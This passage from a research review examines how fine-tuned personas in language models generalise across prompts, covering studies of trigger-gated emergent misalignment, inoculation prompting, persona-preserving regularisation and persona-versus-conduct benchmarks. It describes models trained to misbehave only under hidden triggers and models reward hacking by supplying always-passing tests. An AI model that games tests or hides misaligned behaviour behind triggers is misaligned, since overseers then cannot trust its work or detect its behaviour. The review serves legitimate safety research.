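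At the other extreme, Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama to answer in a conversational tone. An answer passed as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which depends only on sentence length and syllables per word. With most settings, 100 examples were enough for more than 90% of the model's answers to pass, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned at about the same rate. The study also measured how closely each answer's meaning matched a reference answer, but it didn't test for any disposition. It therefore shows only that a very small model can learn a plain style quickly.

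Very small models may depend more on such training because prompting works badly for them. In *Profile-LLM* (2025), a simple instruction to adopt a personality failed to raise the trait scores of Gemma 3 1B, and its openness score fell from 0.61 to 0.42. Gemma 3 27B even adjusted its personality to match modifiers such as "a bit" and "very". This suggests that larger models better understand what a trait involves, but it doesn't show that they would learn a more coherent persona from examples.

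*Persona cartography* comes closest to a fair test of size, because it trained its Big Five adapters on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion. Larger models lost less accuracy on MMLU as the researchers strengthened the traits, so they can apparently tolerate a stronger persona. For most of these models, though, the only measure of personality was a multiple-choice questionnaire. No matched comparison trains one benign persona at several sizes, brings each model to the same elicitation rate in chat, and then measures its behaviour in new formats. Running the email test on character-trained versions of those three Gemma models would be a practical first step.

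## Does the persona stay tied to the prompt or trigger it was trained with?

A model can learn a rich persona that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word. In the clearest case, Su and colleagues trained models to switch character when the user's message contained a short trigger. For each of three traits, they used 500 examples with the trigger and an answer in character, and another 500 with the same questions, no trigger and ordinary answers. The trigger brought out only the trait it was trained with, while the other two stayed low. In Qwen2.5-14B, activity along the internal direction that corresponds to "evil" also rose only with the trigger.

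How much a persona depends on its training cue is therefore a separate question from how much of the model's behavior it changes. Suppose every training question for the cautious financial adviser had mentioned the same bank. The model might check balances, refuse bad loans and back up files whenever the bank's name comes up, and otherwise act like the default assistant. A test would find this rich persona only if it mentioned the bank. The model would fall short of a coherent persona because it needs the training cue, but it would have learned much more than a few phrases.

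### Triggers without a contrast

Half of Su and colleagues' examples showed the model how to behave without the trigger, so the model could learn the difference directly from the data. Saxena (2026) removed that contrast in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* by training three models only on harmful advice. Every training question ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Saxena then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as world leader, with and without that instruction. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

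| Training subject | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Finance | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Extreme sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 2.5% | 26.3% |

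After medical training, the behaviour appeared even on questions unrelated to medicine, but only when the prompt included the tag instruction. After financial training, it appeared much more often without that instruction. Saxena's explanation is that ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge, which makes bad financial advice harder to contain.

Saxena also argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning, not its exact form. When Qwen saw reworded versions of the tag instruction, the rate fell from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%, still far above the rate without any trigger. In a second experiment, the training prompt told the model to start its answer with "it looks like a duck", and phrases about quacking or walking like a duck worked about as well. But every rewording kept either the tags or the word "duck", so keyword association could also explain the results.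 A request to put the answer in brackets, or a plain question about ducks, would be a better test.

### Distance from the default persona

Developers often train a persona under a fixed system prompt without meaning it as a trigger, and the behaviour may or may not carry over to other prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to predict when it will. They propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Prompts such as "You are a counselor" add local personas on top. Training under a prompt close to the default persona should change that persona and so affect behaviour widely, while training under a distant prompt should mostly change the local one.

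In a small motivating experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When a system prompt ordered the trained model to refuse, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of four behaviours under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The prompts included a generic assistant, a merchant, an angel, an alchemist's homunculus and a string of random characters.

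They score each model by its narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

For example, suppose a model trained as a merchant mentions goblins in 60% of its answers under the merchant prompt, and in 5%, 10% and 15% under three other prompts. Its narrowness is 60 − 10 = 50 points. Narrowness is near zero both when the behaviour is equally common under every prompt and when the model never learned it, so it has to be reported with the rate under the training prompt.

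To measure how far a prompt is from the default before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. The distance between a prompt s and the default prompt is then

distance = 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))

where μ is the average activation and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so prompts that put the model in the same state have a distance of 0. The researchers averaged this distance over a band of middle layers.

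Distance and narrowness correlated at 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama, averaged over the four behaviours. Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under more distant prompts tended to stay confined to them. These correlations leave roughly half or more of the variation unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues say that distance predicts which prompts will confine a behaviour more than others, but not how far a given behaviour will spread.

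The correlation also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require a hierarchy of personas. A model can tie a behaviour to a prompt only if it represents that prompt differently from others, so a behaviour is harder to tie to a prompt that barely changes the model's activations. Independent work does at least support the existence of a default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links it to a single direction in a model's activations and reports that some ordinary conversations can make the model drift away from that persona.

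### Which part of the input carries the behaviour

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the learned behaviour inside the fine-tuned models. They gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same input, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. If the behaviour became rarer, the replaced activations had contributed to it. They did this separately for the opening part of the input, which contains the system prompt, and for the assistant header, the short run of markers that comes before every reply whatever the prompt.

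Narrow behaviours depended more on the system-prompt tokens, and broad ones more on the assistant header. In the goblin models whose habit stayed tied to the training prompt, replacing the system-prompt activations removed much of the habit, while replacing the header activations had little effect. The model trained as a generic helpful assistant showed the reverse. For reward hacking, the header mattered in most models. In one model trained under the generic prompt, replacing the header activations at layer 16 cut the reward-hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

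This makes mechanical sense, since every conversation contains the header and a change that takes effect there can appear under any prompt. It is weaker evidence that the header carries a persona, because even a shallow behaviour can become fully independent of its training prompt. Mentioning goblins is a verbal tic with no values or judgement behind it, and it spread by the same route as reward hacking.

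### What earlier training does

Zhao and colleagues changed the models' training history to test whether closeness to the default persona causes a behaviour to spread, which correlations can't establish. They first trained the models on a behaviour with no system prompt, then trained them again under a different prompt. When both stages taught the models to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

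That drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the first stage alone had already raised goblin mentions to 46.4% under the other prompts. Adding the second stage raised them to 68.0%, while the second stage without the first left them at 0.4%. The earlier training did help the second stage's effect spread, but most of the goblin mentions outside the training prompt were already present before the second stage.

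Experiments in which the two stages taught different things avoid this problem. After a first stage of goblin training, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, although that stage had not taught the model to agree with wrong sums. The researchers also trained the model, under a "playful mentor" prompt, to continue ordinary web text just as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the prompt's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When the model then learned reward hacking under that prompt, the narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5. For sycophancy, it was 5.6 instead of 26.0.

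The narrowness of goblin mentions fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, even though the distance had shrunk by more than 90%. A control that aligned two unrelated prompts with each other left the distance almost unchanged but still lowered the narrowness of sycophancy to 16.9, so extra training by itself accounts for some of that effect. Closeness to the default persona seems to be one of several causes of spread, and a weak one for a habit as arbitrary as mentioning goblins.

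### Goblins at OpenAI

Zhao and colleagues chose goblins because OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, as OpenAI describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and by even more after GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, whose system prompt told the model to be an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise mentor. During reinforcement learning, the reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked.

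OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI also says that answers containing these words went into later supervised fine-tuning data, which made the model more likely to use them. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used even more creature words than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction against them in its coding tool, Codex.

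Even so, the habit was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The habit could have spread and still been this concentrated if its rate rose by the same factor everywhere. In a hypothetical case, the rate rises from 1% to 4% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% elsewhere. Narrowness, the difference between the two rates, would grow from about 1 percentage point to about 4. That would make the behaviour seem more tied to the prompt, even though other users would see goblins four times as often. To catch such leaks, researchers need to report ratios as well as differences.

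Zhao and colleagues' "playful mentor" prompt is the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In their small-scale version, which used one round of supervised fine-tuning, goblins appeared mostly when that prompt was present. OpenAI's models had gone through reinforcement learning, and some of their answers were reused as general training data. In the two-stage experiments, earlier training without a system prompt made later goblin training spread beyond its prompt, so the reused answers are a plausible cause of the spread in OpenAI's models. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the reused answers from that of the original reward.

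### Why some triggers leak

In the same small models, a trigger that a developer would expect to work sometimes doesn't. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with one of four fixed system prompts, then asked it general questions.

| System prompt in training | Misaligned answers with it | Misaligned answers under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
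| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| "You are a homunculus…" | 67.0% | 27.7% |

This seems to contradict Saxena's result for medical advice, where Llama showed almost no misalignment without its trigger. After financial training, though, Saxena's Llama kept about two-thirds of its triggered rate without the trigger, which is close to the result for the date here. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the subject of the training. The kind of trigger may also matter, since Saxena's instruction changed what the answer had to look like, while a session number has no bearing on the answer. The homunculus prompt, the only one of the four that describes a character, leaked least.

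O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave an arbitrary trigger a meaning before using it. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about a special context, marked by an invented token, in which AIs may misbehave for research purposes. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with that token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Without the documents, putting the token in the prompt didn't reduce misalignment.

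Some of the training answers were also in German, in capital letters, or in poetic or Shakespearean language, and the documents didn't cover style. These styles carried over to answers without the token, to varying degrees, while much of the harmful advice did not. A developer who sees the persona's style under a new prompt therefore can't assume that the rest of the persona has carried over too. However, the method was sensitive to its settings and didn't work reliably on models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

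### Prompts that bring a persona back

O'Brien and colleagues adapted a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the developer trains the model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the prompt takes away the pressure to learn the trait in general, so the model may show it only when a contextual trigger is present.

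*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how wide that trigger can be. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, and all the training examples used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. In nine of ten runs, the trained model almost never called itself Hitler without a system prompt, even when the formatting instruction was present. Models trained without the inoculation prompt did so 31% of the time.

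When the training prompt was restored, the nine models gave the name nearly every time. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90% of answers from some models and none from others, although the runs differed only in their random seed. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back too, despite having the opposite meaning. A second inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions the way a famous 20th-century person might, confined the persona much better, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

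A model that reacts to both an instruction and its opposite is not following the instruction's meaning. Shared wording may explain some of this, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that it does not fully predict whether a behaviour returns. Prompts were more likely to revive the behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' use of activations to measure how close two prompts are. It also means that a developer can't find all the risky prompts just by searching for the training words.

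The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model's answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip but never when the user was bored on a road trip, so it would have passed an evaluation with only general questions.

A training prompt can accidentally confine a persona that a developer wants to appear everywhere. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a blog post that repeated seven published set-ups, measured this with harmless traits. In one set-up, models learned to answer in French and to be playful, with the same request for playfulness before every training question. After training, both traits were weak without that request, although the developer had wanted to keep the French. Replacing the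 fixed request with thousands of rewordings restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. Irrelevant prompts could also suppress both traits. The results varied by set-up, and each measurement used only one random seed. In a set-up with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread better.

The post recommends varying any fixed text in the training data, but warns that this may not be enough. A model trained with many different system prompts can still tie a behaviour to the markers that surround a system prompt, and show less of that behaviour when there is no system prompt.

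Conversely, a persona trained without a system prompt may weaken when one is present. Maiya and colleagues' character-trained models learned their personas with no system prompt and lost much of their voice in agent tasks that had a long one. On Zhao and colleagues' account, however, such personas should carry over to other prompts, because training without a system prompt should change the shared default persona. In their experiments it did, and goblin training without a system prompt spread easily to other prompts. But those prompts were a sentence or two long, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to contexts built up by documents or several turns of conversation. Asking the character-trained models ordinary chat questions under a short, neutral system prompt would show whether the presence of a system prompt is enough to weaken the persona.

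### Confining a persona on purpose

Sometimes a developer does want a narrow persona, such as a personality that users can switch on. Zhao and colleagues' method for this, persona-preserving regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) under the default prompt

The KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. As a simplified example, suppose that with no system prompt the original model mentions goblins in 0.1% of answers and the fine-tuned one in 50%. If that were the only difference, the penalty would be about 0.69, and training could remove it only by making goblins rare again when there is no system prompt. The penalty does not discourage goblins under the training prompt.

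The researchers tested it with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, from which behaviours normally spread most easily.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
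| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but the behaviour also became rarer under prompts the penalty didn't cover, including a noir detective and a Python programmer. This is some of the best support for a shared default persona, because preserving the model's original behaviour under one prompt helped preserve it under many others. The same penalty also fixed the four leaky triggers, cutting misaligned answers under other prompts to between 2% and 5%. Mixing the original model's answers to ordinary questions into the training data had much the same effect, so a developer can get most of the benefit without changing the loss.

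Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model supply its own always-passing test. Without the penalty, the model exploited the loophole in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts, and the model kept most of its gain in real accuracy. One of those four was the training prompt, so the penalty prevented the hack altogether instead of confining it to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model rarely found the exploit and so was seldom rewarded for it, whereas supervised examples demonstrate a behaviour directly. A developer who trains a selectable persona with rewards, as OpenAI did with Nerdy, would need to check that the penalty doesn't also remove the persona when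 users ask for it.

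## Does a model that speaks as a persona also act on its values?

A model can speak as a persona under every prompt and in every format without acting on that persona's values. The cautious financial adviser might warn each user about risk, then put a client's whole account into one share when it has the tools to do so. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test that scores identity and conduct separately.

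### Two scores for one persona

The test runs 30 items on one combination of a model, a persona and a method for inducing that persona. Each item pairs a prompt, or a short series of prompts, with a rubric, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. Eleven components make up two scores, each from 0 to 1.

Persona-adoption depth measures how firmly the model holds the identity. Its five components are how often the model introduces itself as the persona, how rarely it calls itself an AI, how rarely it admits to playing a role, how well it resists pressure to stop, and whether it puts the persona ahead of the default assistant. One test of resistance is a request to step out of any character and say who it is as a language model.

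Value drift measures how far the persona changes the model's conduct. Three of its six components come from harmful requests: how much less often the model refuses five of them, how readily it engages with them in character, and whether its refusals weaken over nine turns. A fourth scores misaligned answers to open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a fifth scores misaligned answers to moral questions, such as what society should do about people who can't contribute economically. For the sixth, the model writes some Python code and then says whether its knowledge of Python has limits. The answer counts as drift if it is in character and claims knowledge that the character couldn't have.

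Berczi and colleagues tested the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a benign control, Curie. They used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, so the results don't come from small models. They fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and only as Voldemort and Stalin.

### Four versions of Voldemort

All four versions of Voldemort in GPT-4.1 gave the character's name when asked who they were. Their answers differed when a user asked how a leader can silence critical journalists.

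| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Sample answer about journalists | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Refuses | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to a pair of tags | Restrictive media laws and national-security charges | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Find something compromising in their past | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | Turn the populace against them, in Voldemort's voice | 0.99 | 0.64 |

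The second version's scores apply when the tags are present. Its sample answer is plainly harmful, but its value drift is no higher than that of the version that refused, so a single striking transcript is a poor guide to how a persona behaves.

Value drift depended heavily on the wording of the system prompt. Prompts that told the model to stay in character produced drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. "You are Lord Voldemort" alone still produced an adoption depth of 0.85, but a drift of only 0.18. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the instruction to answer in character makes the model act on the persona's values, and that the name alone does not. But a model told to answer every question as Voldemort would may just be following that instruction, so its high drift needn't mean that it holds his values any more deeply.

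Across the grid, many configurations took on the identity with little change in conduct, and none changed its conduct without taking on the identity. The first finding is solid, but the second depends partly on the design. Two of the six drift components count only answers given in character, which caps the score of a model that doesn't speak as the persona. Every configuration also started from a named character. Betley and colleagues' models, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave misaligned answers although their training data named no character. A model of that kind, if included, might well have changed its conduct without taking on an identity.

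### The case of Thor

Berczi and colleagues also tested a persona they hadn't designed. In a reward-hacking study at the UK's AI Security Institute, models that had become broadly misaligned began to call themselves Thor, an AI that "exposes threats to the AI community". Berczi and colleagues gave a fine-tuned checkpoint from that study a system prompt that waived ethical constraints.

The model gave its name as Thor in all eight answers and refused all 40 harmful requests. Its adoption depth was a moderate 0.51 because it reverted to the ordinary assistant's manner when questions went beyond its name. It scored 75 and 85 out of 100 on the two sets of alignment questions, compared with 28 for the Voldemort model with the greatest adoption depth.

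Thor is good evidence that a model can keep a persona's name without any of the traits that should come with it, even after fine-tuning has made the model misaligned. But the 40 refusals appear to be eight samples of each of five requests, which is much weaker evidence than 40 independent tests. It's also unclear whether 75 is a normal score, since Spiral, another persona from outside the main grid, scored 96 and 94 on the same questions in GPT-4o. We can't tell whether the Thor persona lowered the scores without testing the same checkpoint when it isn't Thor.

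Thor's values are also unclear. An AI that wants to expose threats to other AIs has no particular reason to explain how to make poison gas. A better test would give the model a confidential plan to shut down an AI system and a way to leak the plan.

### What counts as a change of values

The same difficulty affects every benign persona. Five of the six drift components measure refusals or alignment, so the score measures little besides movement towards harm. The Curie persona reached deep adoption with no drift, which Berczi and colleagues point out is what a cooperative character should score. The test therefore can't show whether a model has adopted a scientist's priorities or only the name. The cautious adviser would also score zero, whether or not it ever turned down a gamble.

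Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used a measure that can detect benign values. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer in line with one of four constitutions: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical, or "subordinate", which places final authority with humans. Each model learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests. They then asked whether the model would make various statements, such as that one should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm.

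The models acquired the expected profiles, including those whose safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The consequentialist model trained on such narrow data agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones. This is a real change in a 7-billion-parameter model, and a harm score could not have shown it. But the profile measures which statements the model endorses, not how it acts. A stronger test would present a case where the theories recommend different actions and let the model act.

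Small samples and leading questions also make Personascope's numbers less certain. Most combinations had eight samples per prompt. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, eight independent answers give a standard error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the 32 samples used for the four Voldemorts. Averaging over components makes the overall scores less noisy, but the published intervals don't account for differences between training runs or between judgements. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, Voldemort's rate of in-character rationalisation fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and another score, for the tag-gated model, fell from 0.80 to zero. The headline scores all use the open wording. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second judge, the four Voldemorts stayed in the same order on adoption depth, and the system prompt's drift changed only from 0.64 to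 0.58. The choice of judge therefore matters less here than the wording of the questions.

### Prompts against fine-tuning

A two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 adopt the Voldemort persona more firmly than fine-tuning did. For both Voldemort and Stalin, the prompt matched or beat the plain fine-tune on every identity component, although the fine-tune scored higher on a few measures of drift. Maiya and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, where trained characters were harder to break than prompted ones. A commenter on Berczi and colleagues' post pointed out this conflict and asked whether a 70-billion-parameter model simply follows system prompts much better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

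Model size probably explains some of the difference in how firmly a prompted persona holds. Llama 3.3 70B reached an adoption depth of 0.96 as a prompted Voldemort. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35, though it rarely refused the identity questions outright and instead kept answering as the assistant. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses personas supplied in a prompt. If so, how firmly a prompted persona holds also depends on the developer's earlier training.

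Small models can also follow a prompt closely when tested on self-description. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO with LoRA adapters to train models towards "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (empathy and personal values), two poles of the Myers-Briggs personality scheme. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B chose the Feeling answer on 63% of questionnaire items. Training towards Feeling raised this share to 83%, whereas a prompt raised it to 93%. Training towards Thinking lowered it to 39%, and a prompt lowered it to 9%. Prompts may therefore do better in Personascope partly because it focuses on the model's self-description.

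The methods used to create the personas differ even more than the models. Berczi and colleagues trained their tag-gated Voldemort on harmless facts about the character, and the plain fine-tune seems to have used similar material. Maiya and colleagues' training was more extensive, with two stages covering in-character answers and self-reflection. GPT-4.1 instead had a system prompt instructing it to use Voldemort's voice and answer everything in character. A model trained on facts about a character has to infer how he would answer a question about journalists, without being told to answer as him. A fairer comparison would fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the prompted Voldemort's answers and then remove the prompt.

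The tests are a weaker explanation. Maiya and colleagues' role-breaking instructions put prompts at a disadvantage, but Personascope also asks the model to drop the character, and an average score of 0.99 leaves little room for failure on that item.

Personascope's longest item has nine turns, and longer conversations might change the result. In *Persona cartography*, the effect of a system prompt that lowered openness in Llama 3.1 8B wore off over 15 turns, while the effect of an adapter trained for the same purpose held steady. That comparison used 20 conversations for each method and didn't match the strength of the two interventions.

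Berczi and colleagues say their result holds for "permissive models", meaning GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They never fine-tuned Llama, so their comparison with fine-tuning covers only GPT-4.1 and two villain personas. Running Personascope on Maiya and colleagues' public adapters and on prompted copies of the same small models would remove most of the differences between the two studies.

### Prompted personas and the gap between word and deed

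A larger body of work compares what models say about their traits with what they do. Nearly all of it induces the persona with prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing gains against losses. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, to test whether it changes its answer to match. Without an assigned persona, only about 24% of the links between traits and task behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

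Han and colleagues then prompted the models with an agreeable persona and tested which measurements predicted whether the persona was present. With one style of prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The same increase in sycophantic behaviour multiplied them by 1.03, which is almost no effect. A persona prompt for self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not risk-taking in the card game.

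The weak link between a model's self-reported traits and its behaviour may be partly due to the questionnaire. In people too, broad traits such as agreeableness predict particular actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared Big Five questions with questions about the exact behaviour under test, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a game. When the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the specific answers predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the four tasks, about the same as in people. The Big Five answers did not predict behaviour.

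That correlation didn't always hold in a new conversation. It fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, measured by how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models seem to have acted in line with their stated attitude to sycophancy mainly because the statement was still in the conversation. Only two of the 11 models kept a clear link between what they said and what they did across conversations. Persona prompts made the self-descriptions steadier but didn't restore the link in any of the other nine.

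Prompts can still change a model's decisions if they refer directly to the kind of decision involved. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), personas that described an attitude to risk moved a parameter fitted to the models' risky choices between 0.00 and 1.35. Big Five descriptions moved it over a narrower range, 0.07 to 0.92, and also disturbed how the models learned from feedback. A developer can specify caution better with "You prefer the safer option when a choice involves risk" than with a high score for conscientiousness.

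Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, checked more carefully whether their tasks measured the intended traits. They kept 11 scenarios in which people's decisions correlated with their own questionnaire scores, then prompted 14 models to be high (4 out of 5) or low (2 out of 5) on each trait. In 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports were. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average distance was 0.54 for decisions and 0.31 for self-reports.

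This gap is smaller than Han and colleagues' results would suggest. A model that ignored the persona and always scored between 2 and 4 would miss the two targets by 1 point on average. All 14 models did better than that in their decisions, some much better. GPT-4o's decisions followed the persona almost as closely as its self-reports did, with distances of 0.49 and 0.48 respectively.

Part of the remaining gap seems to arise because models don't apply the persona when they choose an action. Yang and colleagues had each model first state its traits, then say which of them the situation involved, then plan an action consistent with them. This reduced the mismatch between self-reports and decisions in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where the mismatch grew by a quarter, so the method may not suit small models.

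### Fine-tuned traits and actual choices

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee even a faithful self-description. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained five models on essays by people with known Big Five profiles. After training, the models' questionnaire answers varied less when the questions were reworded, but their accuracy at reproducing the full five-trait profile stayed near chance.

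Liu and colleagues come closest to running the experiment needed to answer this question, although they trained models for Thinking and Feeling instead of Big Five traits. They fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 12,159 pairs of answers, then tested them on tasks with fixed options, which leave little room for speaking style to show.

The table gives results for the model that changed most and for the one that changed least on these tasks.

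| Test | Model | Before training | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an indirect reply "unclear" | Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9% | 2.7% | 72.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4% | 63.6% | 67.1% |
| Picks the machine with fewer past observations | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.3% | 84.2% | 31.3% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0% | 37.5% | 30.6% |
| Asks for more information before recommending a film | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.0% | 5.9% | 74.8% |
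| | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7% | 64.7% | 68.1% |

Fine-tuning on personality can therefore change a small model's choices, though the effect was large in one model and almost absent in another. Accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed, so the shifts in Llama's choices don't seem to come simply from damage to its general abilities.

It is less clear whether the choices express the trait. Deciding by empathy doesn't imply avoiding a slot machine with a short record. Someone could explain the connection afterward, but Liu and colleagues didn't predict a direction for each task before seeing the results. They also didn't train a control model on pairs that differed in something other than personality, and the control adapter in *Persona cartography* shows how much a training procedure alone can change a model.

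They also prompted the trained models to adopt the opposite trait, and report that 73.9% of 138 shifts kept their direction. They count a shift of zero as kept, and more than 20 of the shifts are zero, for example where a model chose the earlier payment every time under every condition. Without those, the share is a little over two-thirds. A shift can also keep its direction but lose most of its size. On risky lotteries, shifts usually did not even keep their direction. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B took the riskier option in 69.7% of cases, and a Thinking prompt cut that to 24.4%, almost the same as the 22.9% that the prompt produced in the untrained model.

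*Persona cartography* fine-tuned models on Big Five traits and then measured their conduct. Lowering agreeableness changed compliance with harmful requests, and raising it made Llama 3.1 8B give in less often to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Raising it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, but adding the adapter for conscientiousness kept most of the protection with few extra refusals. Refusing or complying is a choice, so these adapters changed the model's choices. An adapter that lowered neuroticism made Gemma 3 27B less frustrated over eight turns with an unsolvable puzzle, but a judge scored the frustration from the model's text, so that result is closer to a measure of how the model speaks than of what it chooses. No one has yet run the card game, or a task with a budget to lose, on a model fine-tuned only to be cautious in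 conversation.

### The right register with the wrong stance

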